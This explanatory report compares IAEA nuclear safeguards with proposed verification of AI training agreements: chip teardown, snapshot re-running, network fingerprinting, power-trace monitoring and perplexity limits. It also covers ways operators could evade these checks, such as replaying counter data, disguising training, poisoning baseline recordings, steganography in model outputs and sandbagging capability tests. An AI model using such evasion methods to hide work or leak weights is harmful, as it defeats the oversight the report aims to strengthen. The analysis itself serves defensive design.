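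The used cloths go back to Seibersdorf, where staff replace the labels with codes that hide which country and place they came from. Staff screen each sample to decide what further analysis it needs. A radiation detector counts gamma rays for an hour, and an X-ray instrument scans for uranium through the unopened bag for four or five hours. The X-ray instrument can detect as little as about 35 billionths of a gram of uranium per square centimetre, or roughly 9,000 of the particles described above, so finding a single particle takes more sensitive methods.

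In bulk analysis, technicians burn the cloth at 600°C, dissolve the ash in acid and measure the average composition of everything that was on the cloth. This can detect around 10^-15 grams of uranium or plutonium, thousands of times less than one such particle contains. But a single highly enriched particle may not show up in the average. If a cloth held 4,999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 93 per cent, the average enrichment would rise only from 0.72 to 0.74 per cent, which is within the method's uncertainty of 1 to 5 per cent.

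The laboratories therefore always analyse individual particles too, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. In one method, analysts spread the particles on plastic film and put the film in a reactor. Particles containing uranium-235 or plutonium-239 leave visible tracks, and an analyst picks out the interesting ones for a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight and counts them. Another kind of mass spectrometer fires a beam of oxygen ions at the particles and can check several thousand in one session. For a pure particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, it measures enrichment to within 1 to 5 per cent.

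*The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, and that Seibersdorf has capacity for at most 20 per cent of them. Laboratories in member states analyse the rest. According to the IAEA, the network had 26 qualified laboratories by 2025, run by 13 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China and Russia all take part.

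The growing workload has slowed the results. Balsley and colleagues say that an average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Urgent samples can be processed fairly quickly. On 16 September 2003, the agency discussed with Iran the results of samples it had taken in August, less than seven weeks earlier.

### Particles that did not match Iran's declaration

Those samples came from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran had admitted in February 2003 that it made centrifuge parts there but said it had never tested them with nuclear material, at Kalaye or anywhere else. The samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared stock. In one room, inspectors found particles enriched to 36 per cent, according to Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet*.

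In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. The tests used 1.9 kg of imported material that officials had earlier said was lost through leaking valves. But Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent with centrifuges, and that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. To check this explanation, the IAEA took samples from all the major imported and Iranian-made components and investigated where the imported ones had come from.

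The particles thus showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not who had enriched the uranium. The agency faced a similar ambiguity in January 2023, when samples it took at Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent. The declared enrichment there was up to 60 per cent. Dawn reported that Iran said "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred. Inspectors cannot use a handful of particles to distinguish a brief fluctuation from deliberate production, so they also needed operating records and measurements of the plant's output.

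Traces of nuclear material can keep a question about a country's declarations open for years. In March 2025, Grossi, the IAEA's director general, was still citing uranium particles found at undeclared locations as evidence against Iran's claim that it had declared everything, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns over sites in Ukraine* (2025).

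### What a finished training run leaves behind

Wiping the surfaces of a data centre would pick up ordinary dust. A chip does arithmetic by switching tiny currents on and off, and the same switches can be reused a moment later. The memory beside the chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Years of heavy use age a chip slightly, so a laboratory might be able to tell a worn chip from a new one. But training a model and answering users' questions would cause much the same wear, and nothing in the silicon would identify the model.

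The finished model is a file, and one with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The servers' storage may also hold training data, logs and unfinished versions of the model, and investigators could learn a lot from these if they arrived in time. An operator who had encrypted the drives could make everything on them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key, whereas the owner of an enrichment plant may scrub it for months and still leave particles behind.

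Ansari lists records of AI training that cloud companies already collect for billing and maintenance, including chip-hours, power draw and network traffic. The H100 chip also has counters for arithmetic operations and memory use. In tests on ten kinds of model, software using such data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. The H100's counters are also accessible through the chip's control software, because engineers designed them for debugging.

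The operator keeps these records and can change them, as with a nuclear plant's account books. An auditor can test them by re-running part of the training, as a form of re-measurement. But once the operator has erased them, a laboratory cannot recover them from the building the way it can find traces of nuclear material in the dust on a plant's walls. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to collect its evidence during the training run or soon afterwards. Copies that the operator does not control, such as an electricity company's meter readings, would be the most durable.

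### Taking chips apart

Laboratories would be more useful for establishing what a chip is. The cryptographic identity check relies on the chip containing the circuits its maker designed. A counterfeiter might put a cheaper processor in an H100's package. A more capable cheat might alter the circuits so that the chip under-reports its work or gives inspectors a false identity.

A laboratory can look for these problems in stages. Microscopes and X-rays can reveal a relabelled or reopened package without damaging the chip, and electrical tests can show whether the chip performs like a genuine one. A thorough search for altered circuits usually destroys the chip. Technicians remove the package, grind or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the wiring from the images.

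This would take a long time for an advanced chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres of silicon. A microscope that recorded a point every five nanometres, at ten million points a second, would take about 37 days to scan one layer and about a year and a half to scan 15. Microscopes with many beams are faster, and a laboratory could also concentrate on the circuits that hold keys and report the chip's identity. If these took up 1 per cent of the area, the same microscope could scan them in about nine hours a layer, but an alteration elsewhere on the chip could still bypass those circuits.

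The laboratory would then have to decide whether the images match the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison among the unsolved research problems and calls for open-source, thoroughly checked designs for a chip's main security features, which would give every laboratory the same reference. Without one, the laboratory needs the manufacturer's confidential design files or a chip it already trusts. Comparing two chips would not reveal a back door that the manufacturer had built into both. Nuclear laboratories do not have this difficulty with natural uranium, because its composition is nearly the same everywhere and no company determines it.

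The number of chips inspectors must destroy depends on where the alteration happened. If the manufacturer changed the design, every chip in the batch would have the change, so a laboratory could find it by examining one or two chips thoroughly. If someone tampered with 1,000 individual chips at a site of 100,000, inspectors would need to sample about 300, the same number they would need to detect 1,000 missing chips. Destroying 300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $9 million, not including the microscope work. Destructive examination therefore suits new batches from the factory, while individual chips already in use are better checked with cheaper tests that leave them working.

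Examining broken chips would reduce the cost, because the circuits in most of them would still be intact enough to photograph. But the operator decides which chips to report as broken and could leave out the altered ones, so inspectors would have to choose at least some of the samples themselves.

### Blind samples and second opinions

The IAEA's rules for handling samples would transfer much better than its instruments. The rules exist because a laboratory can make mistakes, and because a government accused of cheating will say that the laboratory made one. The agency hides the origin of samples from the laboratories and mixes in blind control samples whose composition it knows. It also runs regular comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same kind of material. For samples of nuclear material, it aims for at least two results so that analysts can estimate how much error came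 from the sampling. In bulk analysis of environmental samples, the laboratory keeps part of the dissolved sample.

| IAEA practice | With a sampled chip | With a log or other digital record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean kits that prevent contamination | Sealed, antistatic packaging and a record of everyone who handled the chip | A copy made without starting the server, since starting it changes some files |
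| Codes that hide a sample's origin | Can hide the site and country, but not the maker | Difficult, because user names, machine names and notes can identify the operator |
| Splitting a sample or keeping part of it | Only approximate, using other chips from the same batch | Easy, because every copy is identical |
| Analysis by several laboratories | Separate chips, or one laboratory's images checked by others | Each laboratory works on its own copy |
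| Blind control samples | Chips with known alterations | Logs with known false entries |

Splitting samples is the hardest rule to apply to chips. Two laboratories can each take half of a uranium solution, but if one laboratory grinds away a chip to examine it, the other has only the images. Inspectors could take two or more chips from each batch and keep a spare under seal. The spare would help settle a dispute about the batch's design, but not about whether someone tampered with a single chip. To settle a tampering dispute, the accused government's experts might need to watch the examination, or at least receive the unprocessed microscope images.

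Control samples would also help inspectors decide how many chips to test, by showing how often a laboratory misses altered ones. Suppose the inspectorate sends a laboratory 20 chips with known alterations, mixed in with ordinary ones, and the laboratory finds 15. This suggests that it misses about a quarter of altered chips, so inspectors would need to send about a third more samples to have the same chance of detection as with a laboratory that missed none. Twenty controls give only a rough estimate, but without any, the inspectorate would have to rely on the laboratory's own claims about its accuracy.

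### Which laboratories would do the work

The Seibersdorf laboratory would be poorly suited to examining chips. Its staff use a scanning electron microscope to look for particles at magnifications of 500 to 5,000, but the finest wiring in an advanced chip is tens of nanometres wide and requires far higher magnification. Chipmakers measure impurities in silicon with the same type of ion-beam mass spectrometer as the laboratory, so a few nuclear specialists would recognise some of the equipment. They would still need circuit design experts to interpret their findings.

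The people who could examine chips for an inspectorate already work in laboratories that take chips apart. Manufacturers do this to find out why their products fail, and commercial firms do it to study competitors' technology. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, which American export rules should have kept from Huawei. Other laboratories test the chips in bank cards and passports by trying to extract their secret keys. An inspectorate would want a similar test of an AI chip's identity check. None of these laboratories has had to convince two rival governments that its findings are accurate.

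An AI inspectorate could build its network from these laboratories and run it by the IAEA's rules. Manufacturers could supply reference chips and advice, but they should not certify their own products. If a sample were disputed, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each examine chips from the same batch, and a laboratory in a third country could examine them if the first two disagreed. Both countries already have laboratories in the IAEA's network, which suggests that this is workable, although examining chips, unlike analysing uranium, could reveal another country's commercial designs.

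Setting up such a network would take time, even with experienced laboratories. Balsley and colleagues say that qualifying a new laboratory for the IAEA's network typically takes two to five years. If an AI inspectorate needed as long, it would have to start well before an agreement took effect, or rely at first on the cheaper tests that do not destroy the chip. It would also need new reference samples for every generation of chips, while a nuclear laboratory can use the same uranium standards for decades.

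## Checking what the chips computed

Suppose inspectors have counted a site's 100,000 H100s, kept the count valid with seals and cameras, and had a laboratory confirm that the chips are genuine. They would still not know whether the operator had broken a rule about training. An H100 running at 40 per cent of top speed does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the site does 4 × 10^19. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take:

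10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

In the same 29 days, the site could train ten models with 10^25 FLOP each, or serve customers. Generating one token, a short piece of text, takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters could generate about 100 trillion tokens at the same efficiency. The chip count would be the same in all three cases.

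A month on this site is enough to train a leading model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An inspector who visited once a year could easily miss such a run.

Baker and colleagues divide the auditor's job into four questions: whether the work took place as declared, whether it followed the rules, whether the known sites were used for anything else, and whether there are hidden sites. Satellite images and chip registers help answer the last question, but answering the others requires evidence about the computation itself.

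### Logs and billing records

A cloud company's billing records would show the 29-day run as about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would owe about $140 million, which would be hard to keep out of both companies' accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits and simple plausibility checks. For example, they would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. But a company that trains models on its own chips doesn't bill anyone, and it can forge its internal records.

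In a 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own counters to look for training disguised in twenty different ways. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the study's software was right 98 per cent of the time on average, but only 43 per cent of the time for the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp see a more basic weakness in the method, because the operator's own software reads the counters and could replay readings from a permitted job while a banned one was running. Better analysis of the readings would not reveal this.

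Logs are still worth collecting because they already exist and cost little. A dishonest operator would have to keep its logs consistent with evidence it does not control.

### Saved snapshots and partial re-running

Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. Yonadav Shavit first proposed using this method to enforce rules on large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Baker and colleagues also credit earlier work by Jia and colleagues on proving that a training run took place.

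During training, the operator saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between snapshots. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each snapshot, which is a short string calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so the operator cannot alter a snapshot later without being detected. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, so the hash does not reveal the snapshot. Later, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, a computing cluster guarded by both sides loads the starting snapshot, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the next snapshot.

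If the 29-day run had 1,000 intervals, each would cover about 42 minutes. Re-running ten of them would take 1 per cent of the original computation, so a guarded cluster of 1,000 H100s would need another 29 days to do it. If the operator had lied about the data in 20 per cent of the intervals, ten checks would have an 89 per cent chance of including a false one, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it had lied about 1 per cent. The method is therefore better at confirming the size of a run than at finding a small amount of banned training inside it.

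A match is good but not conclusive evidence that the declared model came from the declared code and data. Inspectors can then check that code and data against the rules. However, an operator might be able to forge snapshots that pass the test without doing the training. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem.

### Accounting for the rest of the computation

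Even a perfect match would not rule out other work on the chips. To check for that, inspectors would have to add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the site could have done. Baker and colleagues describe three signs of hidden work: declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, and the detailed pattern of power use does not fit those jobs.

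This brings back the measurement error that chip counting avoids. Suppose the site runs at 40 per cent of top speed, but the operator says its software is inefficient and manages only 35 per cent. Over the 29 days, the difference would be an eighth of the site's work, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the limit Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for a single training run, but only about 1 per cent of the limit in *A Narrow Path*. An inspector who has questioned the losses at a plutonium plant would recognise the problem, but would need an AI engineer to judge whether 35 per cent was plausible.

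### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all the data that crosses the boundary of a data centre. A device on every outside connection would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only these to the inspectors, while the operator would keep the traffic. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a guarded facility, which would repeat the computation to check that the declared model gave those answers. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

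The design is meant to avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch the same signal but cannot change the other's copy. The operator can therefore see that only hashes are going to the inspectors. An operator could hide messages in unused fields of the data packets or in the packets' timing, so the device overwrites those fields and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. The overwriting needs random numbers, and each side contributes half of the randomness so that neither can choose the result.

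This would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building over the network, but would not stop anyone from training it. Some information could still leak out in the answers to customers. AI models usually choose among several likely words, and if inspectors cannot reproduce each choice exactly, the operator can use the remaining freedom to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per piece of text. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 pieces a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second:

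200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000

At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days. This worst case assumes that the whole site is serving customers and that the operator controls every answer, but it shows why exact reproduction matters. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to move a model but enough to send out a sentence that a hidden model had written.

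Nobody has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that data has no other way out of the building, so guards would still have to stop people from leaving with a drive in a pocket.

### The burden of exact re-running

Both snapshots and network records are more useful if a repeated computation gives exactly the same result, but ordinary AI software often does not guarantee this. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

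To remove these differences, an operator would have to control the order of operations in every part of its software and keep old versions of everything for later checks. Updating one component could bring the differences back. Some fast methods might have no exactly repeatable version. Honest operators would face the same burden as dishonest ones, and might move their work to chips outside the agreement.

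For inference, the overhead of making results repeatable now looks fairly small. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many fast systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. Operators could therefore log these settings instead of redesigning their systems. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that gives repeatable results even when the grouping changes, reportedly with little loss of speed.

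Training is harder to check, because each step starts from the result of the last one and small differences can build up. Re-running only a short interval from a saved snapshot reduces this problem. Inspectors could also accept an approximate match, as Baker and colleagues envisage, although a wider tolerance leaves more room for forgery. An agreement could start with exact checks on inference and approximate ones on training, then tighten the training checks as the software improves. It would also need a procedure for investigating mismatches, which might come from cheating or from a faulty chip.

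### Power patterns

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an outsider could tell from the current flowing to a chip whether it was training an AI model. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

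Training can be distinguished from inference because it has extra steps. Both run data forward through the model, but in training the chip also works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The speed of the update depends mainly on the chip's memory speed, so the arithmetic units are less busy and power use briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with inference. They tested the software on each disguise after preparing it with examples of the other three, and it recognised three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. A separate rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises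 cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If a large run slowed by the same amount, the 29-day job would take 40 to 94 days.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on an H200 and had software flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching it to recognise training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a small sample of chips, or respond only to alarms that occurred on many chips at once.

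Someone could also cheat while the permitted work is being recorded. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm level, the software completely stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise these recordings as carefully as they verify a state's first declaration of nuclear material.

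Both studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Installing a sensor on every chip would also be expensive, and a meter for the whole building might be enough for some purposes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests this idea, but with simulated power data, for lack of real measurements.

Changes in how companies train models may hinder these checks more than any disguise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that this stage now uses more computation than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that much of it is inference. The developers of the model Beam, for instance, pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then did reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips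 for another four. Operators can run the attempts on one group of chips and the updates on another, and the first group's power use might look much like that of chips serving customers. Neither power study recorded this kind of training.

A power recording also cannot show whether training was permitted. It is most useful where an agreement allows a site to do only inference, or where the operator says its chips were idle.

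### Security features on the chips

The most precise evidence would come from the chips. Many already have some form of secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. Some also offer Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it and lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. Baker and colleagues describe how a chip with these features could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Inspectors would check the signature, and a complete set of certificates would show that the chip had done no work beyond what they record.

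Confidential Computing provides a limited version of such certificates, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this kind. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to trust the chip's maker, as they would with the cryptographic identity check. For the next few years, chip certificates seem more useful as a supplement than as the main evidence.

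### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining the methods in six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could answer all four of the auditor's questions without the other layers. The table gives one way to evade each layer and what might detect the evasion.

| Layer | A way around it | What might catch this |
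|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Use a hidden flaw to forge the certificates | Power sensors, which do not rely on the chip's own reports |
| Network taps between chips | Send hidden work over connections that nobody taps | Power sensors, or a comparison of declared work with the site's capacity |
| Power and other physical sensors, with partial re-running | Keep the hidden work within the margin of error | Chip certificates, which are more exact |
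| Whistleblower programmes | Use a few loyal and closely watched staff | All three technical layers |
| Interviews with staff | Rehearse the answers | Whistleblowers, or records that contradict the answers |
| National intelligence | Keep the project off ordinary phones and networks | Interviews and on-site sensors |

If each of the six layers had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a violation, and all were independent, at least one would reveal it about 88 per cent of the time. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A small and loyal team would weaken all three layers that depend on people, and a fault in the guarded cluster could affect both kinds of outside device. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, the chance would fall to about 66 per cent.

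The layers also have to cover every question, because a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. Five good ways of checking declared training are of little help if nobody checks what the chips did the rest of the time.

The layers that depend on people could start soonest, because they need no new hardware. A secret project would also need many people to stay silent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project could probably use fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect the numbers to fall as AI takes over more of the work. The people involved can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since somebody has to find the flaw in the chip or tamper with the sensor.

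Most of the technical work is at an early stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop on verification, attended by about 40 people, as the first of its kind. The attendees largely agreed on a first system, in which operators declare their work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a guarded cluster. Demonstrations of such a system had barely begun. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, bring equipment the agency has used for decades.

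### How the IAEA checks what a plant is used for

Nuclear inspectors also have to check how operators use equipment that they are allowed to have. A research reactor can make isotopes for hospitals, but it can also make plutonium. The IAEA's cooling-water monitors help to tell the difference, because they show how much heat the reactor has produced:

heat output = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

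If a reactor heats 600 kilograms of water a second by 10°C, it is producing about 25 megawatts. Natural uranium fuel yields roughly one gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat, so at this power the reactor would take about 320 days to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. An operator who declared 100 days at this power, but whose monitor showed 320, would have to explain where the extra plutonium was.

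A heat meter in a data centre could test an operator's claim that half the chips were switched off all month, but it couldn't show what the other half were computing. A reactor produces heat and plutonium in a fairly fixed proportion, so inspectors can use its heat to estimate how much plutonium it has made. But banned and permitted training can produce exactly the same heat.

Design information verification, the IAEA's check of a plant against its declared design, may transfer better. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks of data centres for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. The same inspectors could check the cables. Thousands of chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a server or a small group of servers can usually answer a customer's question alone. Scher and Thiergart have explored limits on the speed of these connections.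 If an agreement required slow connections at sites that only serve customers, inspectors could compare the cables and network switches with the approved design, as they now do with pipes in nuclear plants, and put seals on the cabinets.

This would let inspectors replace some software checks with physical inspections, which the IAEA knows how to do. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the limit would need regular revision. It also wouldn't help at sites where large training runs are allowed and inspectors need to know which model the operator trained.

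### Limits on ability instead of computation

Some AI companies now want to limit what models can do rather than how much computation goes into them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and if that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

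Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed perplexity as a measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

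A limit on ability is attractive mainly because it would not need to change whenever researchers found a more efficient way to train. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of METR, which published this analysis, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing development because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. McCandlish's figures support this view, since a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026.

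Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The post gave the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the pretrained model and does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic's post warns that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, and that they could meanwhile find better ways to train models.

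The measurement itself would be easy for an inspector. Testing a model with 500 billion parameters on ten million pieces of text takes about 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under half an hour. Re-running 1 per cent of a large training run takes 100,000 times as much computation.

It is hard to know that the test is fair. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which it can hardly give to competitors or foreign inspectors. A public set of texts would not work either, because a company could train its model on those texts, which would make the model look better than it is. Inspectors would probably want freshly written text. They would also have to correct for models dividing text into pieces of different sizes, for example by measuring the loss per character.

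A company trying to stay under a limit would instead want to make its model look worse. It could hand over an early snapshot, or have the software add small errors to the predictions. A laboratory can measure uranium's enrichment without this problem, but inspectors testing a model would also have to confirm that it was the one the training run produced, and that the company had no better one elsewhere. They would need snapshots, re-running and an account of the remaining computation to do so, so a limit on ability would add a test to the auditor's work and remove little of the rest.

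It would also be unclear which model to test. Lambert notes that developers now add examples of step-by-step reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, and doubts whether a pure pretrained model still exists. An agreement could require testing the model at several stages, including after it is finished, and using programming or science exams as well as perplexity. Inspectors would then need repeated access to the model, whereas they need only enter the building to count chips.

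## Security clearance and the protection of secrets

Inspectors who test a company's best model, or re-run part of its training, come close to secrets that its competitors and several governments want. Nuclear inspectors work near secrets too, and the IAEA has long-standing rules about who may enter a plant and what they may see there.

### How an IAEA inspector gets in

IAEA inspectors are international civil servants. The agency's statute forbids them to take instructions from any government, including their own, or to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model text for comprehensive agreements, also bars the agency from passing on what it learns in a country to any other state, organisation or person. The agency can, however, give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff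 who need it for their work. It can also publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

Before an inspector can work in a country, the director general sends the government that person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can withdraw its acceptance later. The model text does not require the government to give a reason. After a refusal the agency proposes someone else, and the matter goes to the Board only if repeated refusals hinder inspections. Advance notice of a visit includes the inspectors' names. The government may send officials with them, provided the officials do not delay the inspectors.

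A national security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust someone with classified information. The model text does not require inspectors to have one. A host can investigate a proposed inspector during the 30 days, but it then decides only whether to accept the person.

This works largely because inspectors rarely need to see classified material. On routine inspections, they may visit only agreed points in a plant and examine its records. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and a government can require inspectors to read especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna.

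### Iran's refusals in 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including enrichment specialists. Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

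Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a diplomat in Vienna who said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors from the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by those four countries. If the diplomat was right, Iran rejected these inspectors because of their governments' actions, even though the inspectors took no orders from them.

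Two months later Grossi called the loss a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board took no action against Iran at its meeting that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

An AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable than a nuclear one to states refusing particular inspectors, because few of its staff would have experience of training large models. Suppose a state has accepted 30 inspectors, only five of whom have that experience. If it then rejects those five, the other 25 can still count chips and check seals, but none of them can judge whether a training log is plausible. Many of the best-qualified people would also be American or Chinese, and each country would probably refuse those from the other.

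An agreement could limit a state to, say, two refusals of inspectors a year, or require it to keep accepting an inspector until it has accepted a replacement with the same expertise. Governments would probably resist such limits, because refusing inspectors is their simplest way to keep spies off the team.

### Seeing enough of a centrifuge hall

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors find out what they need to know. Centrifuge plants are the most useful precedent for data centres. Their machines and pipework reveal commercial secrets that could also help another state make a bomb. But inspectors have to see the pipes, because an operator could reconnect them to produce weapons-grade uranium. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2016) that a large commercial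 plant could make about 12 significant quantities a month by rearranging one-eighth of its capacity.

The first attempts to inspect enrichment plants went badly. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by an American government laboratory, an IAEA veteran recalls that inspectors asked to enter the Dutch plant at Almelo and were refused. From outside, they could not assure anyone that the plant wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

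Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, finds that disagreements, especially about access to sensitive areas, delayed a common safeguards approach for over a decade. The project produced one in the early 1980s, with Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia taking part alongside the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were partners in the same enrichment business, had trouble agreeing. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement for the enrichment plant at Almelo.

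Under the Hexapartite approach, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times, at two hours' notice. They compare the pipework with photograph albums of the layout that the agency has already verified. Two hours gives an operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but probably far too little to undo a rearrangement of the pipes, which Goldston and colleagues think might take days.

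The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) gives designers more detailed advice. It divides the activities in a centrifuge hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they watch and those the operator should conceal. Fixed routes can give inspectors a view of the pipes without showing them the machines. The guide recommends curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area would not solve the problem. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant, in a store that both the IAEA and the state have sealed.

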